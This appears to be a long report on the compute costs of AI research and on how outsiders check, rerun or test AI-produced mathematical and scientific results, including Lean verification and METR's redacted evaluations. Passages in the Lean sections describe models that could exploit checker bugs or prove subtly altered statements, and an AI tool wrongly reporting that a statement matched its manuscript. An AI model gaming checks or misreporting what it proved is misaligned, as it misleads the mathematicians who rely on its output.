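The share of joint papers was well below this baseline in every major subfield. But the baseline is very high because it assumes that authors pair up at random. Under that assumption, if 80% of authors are academics, which is close to the mix in this collection, 67% of five-author papers would be joint. People mostly write papers with colleagues they see every day, so almost any two kinds of institution would fall short. The number of joint papers also roughly tripled over the five years. Including estimates for unidentified affiliations, joint papers grew by 48% in 2025 and purely academic ones by 33%. The study therefore gives little reason to think that compute is keeping universities and companies from working together.

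### What a few chips can still do

Much good research needs very little compute. For their own study, Maganur and Kejriwal paid $19.62 to have a small OpenAI model read the affiliations on their whole collection of papers, which came to more than 73 million tokens. The work needed no hardware beyond a laptop. They chose the OpenAI model over a slightly more accurate Google model because the Google model would have cost much more.

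Academic groups can even do some pretraining. The original developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 chips for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100 chips could train the same model in 18 days with better software settings. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000 in 2024. Renting the chips for the required 1,728 chip-hours would cost about $3,500 at $2 per chip-hour. A group could instead buy two gaming chips for about $4,000 in total, but training would take 108 days.

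Training time rises steeply with the size of the model:

| Parameters | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 12 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 77 days | 32 days |

Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps and extrapolated, so a real run with crashes and restarts would take longer than they estimated. A useful experiment also needs several runs. Comparing five sets of training data on a one-billion-parameter model, for example, would take three months on four A100s.

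Important ideas can be cheap to try. According to Klyman and colleagues, Google spent less than $1,000 on compute in 2017 to train its first transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models. That excludes the researchers' salaries, but a university could have afforded the compute. However, nobody could have known from that first model what transformers would do at a thousand times the size, and companies spent far more to find out.

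### Which research is out of reach

The boundary runs roughly as follows, using the hardware figures above.

| Research | What it needs | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, new datasets, tests of models through an API | A laptop and a modest token budget | Almost anyone |
| Adapting small open-weight models or studying how they work | One to eight chips for days | Most AI groups |
| Controlled pretraining experiments with up to about 3 billion parameters | Four to eight good chips for weeks or months | Better-equipped groups |
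| Pretraining a model with tens of billions of parameters or more | Hundreds of chips for months | A few universities and national centres |
| Experiments on how to train a frontier model | Many thousands of chips, engineers and repeated runs | Frontier labs |

The richest universities are closer to the last row than one might expect. Harvard's Kempner Institute could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek V3, which used a variant of the H100, in about 144 days if it devoted all 808 of its H100s and H200s to the job. Including earlier experiments would raise the total compute to four to eight times that of the final run, if the ratios found for MiniMax and Z.ai apply. The institute would then need between a year and a half and just over three years to produce a model that was strong in 2024. It would also need engineers to keep hundreds of chips working together for months, and few academic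 groups employ such people.

The shortage of chips mainly affects people who study AI itself, especially those who want to change how a large model learns. It matters much less to scientists who only want to use AI, whose main obstacle is paying for tokens.

Even those researchers can often start with a small model. If a new training method works on a model with a billion parameters, they can publish it, and a company may take it up. But they can't find out whether it still works on a model with a trillion. Some methods that help small models do nothing for large ones, and some abilities are too weak in small models to study. An academic with a promising result has to wait for a lab to try it at full size, and the lab may never publish what happened.

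## Who can check a result that an AI system produced?

Scientists trust a finding more once someone else has replicated it, but "replicating" an AI-produced result can mean three different tasks. Checking a result means verifying that a finished output, such as a proof or a measured effect, is correct. Rerunning the process means repeating the computation that produced it, with the same model, prompts and budget. Testing a capability claim means independently measuring what a model can do, how often it succeeds and at what cost.

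Anyone with a large enough computer can check the formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the 10,000 agents that found it or say how often such an effort would succeed. Checking a proof doesn't require knowing where it came from, so withheld prompts and unreported failures don't prevent it, though they do hinder reruns and capability tests.

### Why checking can cost so much less than finding

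Finding the factors of 8,051 by trial division takes 22 failed primes before reaching 83, but checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Proofs often work the same way, because the searcher explores many routes that lead nowhere and the checker follows only the one that worked. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper has 166 pages, according to the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. At a guess of 800 tokens per page, that is about a millionth of the 130 billion tokens the agents wrote.

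Expert referees can still need months to check a long, difficult paper. A formal proof lets a computer do most of that checking. A blogger at Grey Enlightenment, who spent $1,300 on subscriptions and extra usage to get a mathematical result of his own, expected the formal version to take at least another month. In his experience, Lean checks a finished proof quickly, and the time is spent on failed attempts and revisions before Lean accepts one.

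### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Someone first writes the theorem's statement in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a shared library of more than two million lines. The model then supplies the proof. The proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the model found it by insight or by trying things at random.

Lean translates the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If every step passes, the statement follows from Lean's axioms. People don't have to read the proof, but they do have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, because the kernel has no access to the intended meaning.

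Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a false statement that Lean accepts as well-formed in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). An obvious way to write Fermat's Last Theorem is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

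That slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy is worse, because a model can then prove it without solving the problem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that code can even redefine the natural numbers or basic arithmetic, so that a theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but states something different.

Buzzard asks four questions about any AI-written Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement, and not a subtly altered one? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Software can answer the last three, but answering the first takes someone who knows the mathematics and can read Lean.

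### How much expert work is left

The amount an expert must check depends on the definitions behind a statement, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. If Mathlib already contains the definitions, the expert may have only a few lines to read. But according to Buzzard, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

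Buzzard also discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups that the company Axiom recently announced. The meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In his view, the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system was able to prove the theorem. This is reasonable evidence, since a wrongly defined group would probably have made the statement false, but it does not replace reading the definitions.

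In *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system translated 20 papers into Lean, and four experts in mathematical optimisation compared the 494 resulting statements with the originals. They judged 473 faithful. Lean had accepted complete proofs of all the other 21, about 4% of the total.

Learning to do this kind of checking doesn't have to take long. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to later check formal versions of his own research papers, and he describes himself as probably the worst student on the course. But he was checking his own theorems, so he knew what the formal statements should be. Someone new to the field could learn as much Lean and still not notice that a condition was missing. Taylor's method also requires a subscription to a frontier model, because he doesn't write the Lean code by hand.

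### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released as 17.4 million lines of code in 175,187 files, without a paper. At five seconds a line, one person would need about 12 working years to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof on November 21, the day after the release.

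The statement took little work to check, because Mathlib already had one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. Volunteers put it in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that it was identical to the theorem in Alpöge's code, which ruled out a hidden redefinition.

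Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled all the files on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He also published the proof as a 62-gigabyte file of bare logical steps, which other people can check without compiling anything. Checking this file is quicker than compiling the source code. It is also safer, because AI-written source code could in principle delete a user's files, whereas the exported file can't run any commands.

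By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled it on his university's servers and checked the proof with two kernels, as he recounts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of only about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein also checked.

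| What was checked | Where | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof, with the checker con-leche | Sutherland, 64 processor threads | 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Full proof, with the checker nanoda | Sutherland, 80 processor threads | 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| Shortened proof, with six kernels | Rubinstein, Waterloo's servers | 5 hours |

The fastest of these checks needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. A cloud machine with that much memory rents for a few dollars an hour, so anyone who has downloaded the file can check one of the most famous theorems in mathematics for well under a dollar.

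The volunteers used several checkers because any one of them might have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. Some mathematicians worried that an agent might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner has never seen one do so unless asked, but he wrote the checker con-leche partly in response. It comes with a formal proof that, given the usual axioms of set theory, it cannot accept a false theorem. It grew out of an experiment he began while on leave from work in July.

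The communities announced their verdict before all the runs had finished. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported file on the morning of November 22. That kernel had already accepted every module separately, and the shortened proof later passed all six kernels, so there is no serious doubt left about the result.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose proof they were checking. The checks were less circular than this suggests, because separate checking programs produced the verdicts and both men published their records so that others could repeat the work.

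Some formal proofs take more hardware to check than a mathematician has available. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes, so he depended on the company to check its own work. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a more extreme case, a Lean library confirming the Riemann hypothesis for zeros up to a height of 10⁸. Building it took more than 240,000 processor-hours on a British supercomputer, equivalent to about five months on a 64-core machine. However, these jobs run on ordinary processors, not the scarce chips that AI models need.

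### Who reads the October manuscripts?

OpenAI's October release is harder to check because most of it came without formal proofs. Buzzard says about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, while Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete formal proof at 42%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none with Lean code, over a sign error. Another 14 needed repairs within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

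Lean code alone doesn't show that a paper's result is correct either. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet answered all four of his questions, though he knew of no reason to expect failures.

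AI can help with this work, but not reliably. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechAlign*, built a tool that identifies the definitions a formal statement depends on, and used it in a preliminary review of 201 main results from the October release. In one project, the tool narrowed 4,550 declarations to 24. The manuscript describes a two-dimensional object, but those 24 declarations showed that the formal statement doesn't require two dimensions. OpenAI mentions the omission in its notes. Astra had access to the whole project but reported that the formal statement matched the manuscript's.

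The remaining 55% of the release is about 400 manuscripts, which people will have to read or have formalised. If a postdoc spends one week on each, at the $2,300 a week estimated earlier, the reading costs about $900,000. That is of the same order as the computing bill for the whole release, very roughly $400,000 to $4 million, but OpenAI doesn't have to pay for the reading. Journals rarely pay referees, so most of the cost falls on the universities that employ them.

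One week per manuscript is a guess, and for some it is far too little. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a careful reader would have to check all three.

The company that produced a proof may be able to formalise it more cheaply than outsiders can read it. In 2005, two experts estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* assumes that a research page takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's paper. OpenAI's model took 17 hours. This comparison favours the model, because 17 hours is elapsed time and many agents may have been working at once. A commenter on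 the post guessed, without giving a basis, that the computing cost $1 million or $2 million.

AI models are also making it easier to find mistakes in ordinary papers. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page attempt at the same problem by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that another mathematician had been reading the attempt for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Referees are still needed, because finding one error is much easier than establishing that there are none.

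### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

A formal proof can also establish a theorem without vouching for the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked Astra to put into Lean a proof that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 for *x* ≥ −1

The original proof wrongly factorised the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

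Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. At one point, the written proof bounds a function by using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem uses five, which makes it a weaker result with a different proof. They argue that the written version needs peer review like any other paper because Lean hasn't checked it, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

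They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That claim is about the worst case and doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice. The mismatches in the actual code are better evidence. These mismatches matter to someone who wants to reuse the written estimate with four derivatives, but not to someone who only wants to know whether Navier–Stokes solutions can break down.

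### When the check needs a laboratory

Outside mathematics, researchers can rarely check a result with anything like the kernel of a proof assistant, the small program that verifies each step of a formal proof. Some computational results can be checked almost as directly, such as the attack on HAWK, which Anthropic's researchers confirmed by running it. But to check a claim about a drug or a new material, somebody has to do a physical experiment.

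In 2025, Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University tested suggestions from Google's AI co-scientist, a system of agents that proposes hypotheses. The system had suggested three kinds of proteins that drugs might target to treat liver fibrosis, a buildup of scar tissue in the liver. All three kinds regulate how genes are switched on and off. Peltz's team tried suitable drugs on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. The result is encouraging, but finding out whether the drugs help patients would take clinical trials, which last years and cost far more than any token bill in this field.

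In another test of the same system, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, it proposed that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses, which the group had already concluded but not yet published. Penadés told the BBC that the research had taken ten years, including the time needed to prove the answer. Starting with the right hypothesis would have saved him years, but he would still have had to do the experiments. The system also had a head start, because a paper his group published in 2023 contained part of the answer.

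In materials science, the best-known dispute concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets came from computer predictions. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

Leeman and colleagues, including chemists from Princeton University and University College London, went through the published X-ray data by hand. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed. The A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, agreed that a person could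 analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The critics did this check without a furnace, but they needed years of experience with crystals, which the robots had not made any less scarce.

In 2023, Google DeepMind published about 380,000 crystal structures that its GNoME system predicted to be stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of them independently, or 0.2%. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, trying to make all 380,000 would take about 300 years.

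Independently testing a result in biology can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which did not involve AI, spent about $2 million over eight years repeating influential laboratory studies. It planned 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50 from 23, partly because the papers left out details that other laboratories needed. The average cost was about $40,000 per completed experiment. The effects it measured were typically 85% smaller than the original ones.

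At that price, the small experimental group that costs $600,000 a year could run 15 such tests in a year if it did nothing else. Even if each hypothesis cost $1,000 in tokens, all 15 would cost $15,000. Free tokens would therefore save the group little, but another technician or a faster instrument might help it run more tests.

### Knowing that it is true, and knowing why

A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. Maier wrote in November that nobody could explain the Riemann proof from end to end, including Alpöge, who had said he had not mastered large parts of it. A prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it.

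Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is useful even without understanding the proof, because thousands of published results assume it and mathematicians can now use them without that condition. But the proof covers only the zeta function and a related family called Dirichlet *L*-functions. Mathematicians would like to extend it to much broader families, and to do that they have to know which of its steps depend on the special case.

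Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971. Mathematicians are less used to having a result without an explanation, because a proof has normally provided both. According to Torres, Terence Tao now ranks AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they are, and he placed the Riemann proof at the undigested end because it existed only in Lean.

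People have begun working through the argument, and they don't need an unreleased model to do it. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Sernau's team also posted a more readable edition of the shortened code, at about 300,000 lines. A mathematician working full-time at five seconds a line could read it in about ten weeks, but probably wouldn't understand it.

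## Can outsiders rerun the process or test what is claimed for a model?

Mathematicians could check OpenAI's September proof on Navier–Stokes and Alpöge's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis without the models that found them, but they could not have repeated either search. This limitation matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model could do the same on another problem and how much to budget for it.

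### What a rerun needs

A rerun needs the same model, prompts, tools and budget. A grant could supply the budget, but it would do little about the rest.

| What is needed | How it can be missing | Would money help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The lab never released it, or has since withdrawn or changed it | No |
| The prompts | The lab published few or none | No |
| The tools | Outsiders lack the software that coordinated the agents, or the data the agents could search | Partly, since engineers can build a substitute |
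| The same output | A model gives different answers to the same prompt | Partly, since many runs give a success rate |
| The budget | The search cost millions of dollars | Yes |

All of these obstacles apply to the Navier–Stokes search. The model was unreleased, and OpenAI upgraded it partway through, so even OpenAI would need both versions to repeat the search. Staff also steered the agents with follow-up prompts. OpenAI says these prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results, which would be different in a second run.

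The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. A rerun would need a copy from before September 8, when OpenAI published the proof, because agents with today's internet could look it up. The training data of later models may include the proof, so a university that can one day buy a model as strong as OpenAI's won't learn much by testing it on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Companies can also withdraw released models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw code-davinci-002, a programming model that about 100 academic papers had used. It kept the model available to researchers only after they protested. OpenAI may also change the tools, hidden instructions or default amount of reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, though it keeps the parameters of a dated API version fixed. A scientist who worked in a chat window may be unable to reproduce the work a few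 months later.

Outsiders who want to rerun the work behind the October manuscripts mainly lack the model and the prompts. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used. Those ten also came with what OpenAI called reasoning traces, which Leech and colleagues describe as a compressed summary of the model's attempts. Since most of the results came from a single prompt, an outsider could make a reasonable guess at the missing prompts. But wording can matter a great deal. In Anthropic's work on AES, the model produced nothing useful until a researcher rewrote the instructions.

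Even with everything else in place, the output would vary. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software usually picks one at random. A researcher can set the software to always pick the most likely token, but a hosted model's output may still differ between runs. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order can depend on how many other requests the provider is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that change can affect which one is picked, and all the text that follows may be different.

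Outsiders could therefore at best repeat a search many times and compare success rates, which is impractical when each search is expensive. Suppose OpenAI's set-up had an even chance of solving Navier–Stokes. We would learn very little from a single failed rerun, because it would happen half the time. Five failures in a row would happen only 3% of the time, but five reruns at $6.5 million each would cost $32.5 million.

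### Successes without the failures

In August, OpenAI published ten solutions to open problems at a token cost of less than $2,000, either in total or, as Willison (2026) read it, for each one. Willison pointed out that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had paid to try without success. He also wanted to see the prompts. The missing number makes an enormous difference. Suppose the $2,000 was the total and every attempt, successful or not, cost $200. The same ten proofs could then have come from any of these projects:

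| Problems tried | Problems solved | Success rate | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | $200 |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | $1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | $20,000 |

A reader who sees only the ten proofs can't tell which row is right. A mathematics department could safely budget $200 for its favourite problem if the first row is right, but would almost certainly lose the money if the last row is.

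Earlier in 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The announcement included a comment by the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, which Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* quotes. She noted that the result does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof, and that without this context it is easy to misjudge what AI can do in research mathematics. She added that many mathematicians have that context from their own experience.

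Wood's point is about a kind of failure that takes up a lot of people's time. A model that gives up wastes only tokens, but somebody has to read a convincing wrong proof. First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians, gives an idea of how often the models of early 2026 produced such proofs. It consisted of ten research problems whose solutions the organisers had kept unpublished. The Sociable reports that the organisers tried systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and two held up under expert review. A postdoc who spent a week on each proof would have needed ten weeks to find the two good ones. Those models are now old, and formal proofs have since removed much of this checking.

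OpenAI also tried the ten problems with an unreleased model. According to The Stack, OpenAI claimed that the model may have solved five, but its researchers had prompted the model along the way and had not kept clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI was open about this and acknowledged that the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. For some problems, people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit.

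Choosing the best of several attempts can raise a model's success rate. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Both figures are accurate, but the higher one applies only if someone pays for five attempts and can recognise a correct one.

The October release was better in this respect because OpenAI gave the number of problems tried, about 4,000. The resulting success rate of 9.3% still doesn't answer Wood's question, because it doesn't distinguish attempts that produced no proof from those that produced a wrong one.

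### What a fair test costs

It is easier for outsiders to give a released model fresh problems and count both successes and failures than to rerun the process. Simple question-and-answer tests are cheap. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, paid $2,767 to run OpenAI's reasoning model o1 through seven standard benchmarks. The older GPT-4o cost $109, mainly because it wrote far less before answering.

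Tests of agents cost more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. They cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per run, but most of the tasks were short. *PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025) gave agents up to 12 hours to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper. One pass through its 20 papers with o1 cost about $8,000, and grading by another model added $66 per paper.

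At 2026 prices, a benchmark of long tasks can cost more than that. Each run of the 200-step agent described earlier costs about $19 in cached input with GPT-6.2 Astra, plus up to $16 in output. Running 100 tasks five times each therefore costs up to $17,500 for one model at one setting.

Testing a claim like October's would cost more still. If a model solves a fraction *p* of the problems and a tester tries *n* of them, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

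1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The tester needs 360 problems to measure a success rate of about 9.3% to within three percentage points. At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, trying each problem once would cost $36,000 to $360,000. The small machine-learning group described earlier has $100,000 a year for materials, equipment and computing, so it could afford the lower figure but not the higher one. The tester would also have to find that many open problems of similar difficulty, and people to judge the answers. The model that produced the October results was not for sale, so the tester could not have run this test on it even with enough money.

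Organisations that evaluate frontier models full-time need far more money than a benchmark costs. METR, one of the best known, is an American nonprofit that studies what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. METR (2025) estimated that each of its three main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026. The total of about $15 million is roughly the customer price of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. METR also receives some free access and tokens from AI companies, as it discloses on its website.

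### What evaluators get to see

A few evaluators can test models that are not for sale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Besides METR, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face, but none of these four organizations is a university.

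Anthropic says it uses this arrangement because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Evaluators are supposed to see the unpublished information on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions.

METR's outside assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It included about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. At the $330,000 a year assumed earlier for AI company staff, the labour would cost about $175,000, nearly as much as the small theory group costs for a year. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

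No outside academic could have gathered the evidence METR received. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of that evidence, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute by domain, benchmark scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

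Readers can't judge all the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. The report says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

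METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgement. In a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August report, and without that outside access the public would have known only the more reassuring public version. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, although Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated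 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

But METR depends on the company's goodwill. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

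METR's assessments cover risk and the pace of AI development. They may help a government decide whether to worry, but mathematicians can't learn from them how often an unreleased model solves open problems, or at what price.

### The dispute over Buckmaster's drafts

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting drafts of their work on fluid equations into OpenAI's Codex for months when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions or given the model access to them. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying that OpenAI employees told him the model did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer. He does not know whether OpenAI used the drafts, and he has not accused it of doing so.

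In its announcement on September 8, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and said they had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. The company could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. The next evening, it made a stronger claim to The New York Times, saying it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system, including through training.

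The denial goes back two months from that statement, to early July, so it covers the pair's breakthrough on August 15. It does not cover the earlier months of their work on the problem, which had lasted almost a year, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's.

Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the drafts depends on the type of account used. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) explains that OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but does not train on content from business accounts or the API by default. Live Science could not establish which type Buckmaster had used.

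The mathematics doesn't settle the dispute either. Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof applies a smooth external force to the fluid, an approach he and Alpöge were pursuing and he believed almost nobody else was working on. At a press briefing, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company's model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way. But Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's.

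There are innocent explanations for that. Two of the four official versions of the problem allow an external force, and OpenAI assigned some of its agents to those versions. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach in earlier work, which OpenAI's paper discusses. The agents could also search a stored copy of the internet. They would therefore likely use a similar method whether they had read the drafts or only the published papers.

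The following records could decide more of it, and nearly all of them are in OpenAI's hands.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Type and settings of the pair's accounts, with dates | Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on their sessions |
| Training data for the internal model and the models it was built from | Whether text from the drafts, or data derived from it, went into training |
| Access logs for the sessions | Whether an employee or agent opened them |
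| All prompts and agent transcripts | When the idea of a smooth force first came up, and who or what introduced it |
| The agents' stored copy of the internet | Whether they could have found the idea in published work |

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used and, later, the proof. Those materials would cover part of the fourth row. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, which would presumably need all five rows.

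An investigator who found no trace of the drafts in the training data would come close to clearing OpenAI. Searching for distinctive formulas could work, since they remain when names are removed from a document, but it might miss data that OpenAI had derived from the sessions in another form. Finding the drafts would not show whether they had made a difference. To test that, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and repeat the search several times, at a cost that nobody is likely to pay.

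The dispute may affect how mathematicians behave even if OpenAI did nothing wrong. Terence Tao warned that a mere rumour of progress can now set off a massive AI effort, and that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas as a result.

### When there is a good reason for secrecy

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had informed the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

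Most independent cryptographers can't check such a claim because the methods are unpublished, not because of the cost. Anthropic could safely publish its attack on HAWK because no system in use relied on the scheme. The December findings concern algorithms that people do use, so publishing the methods would help attackers as well as reviewers.

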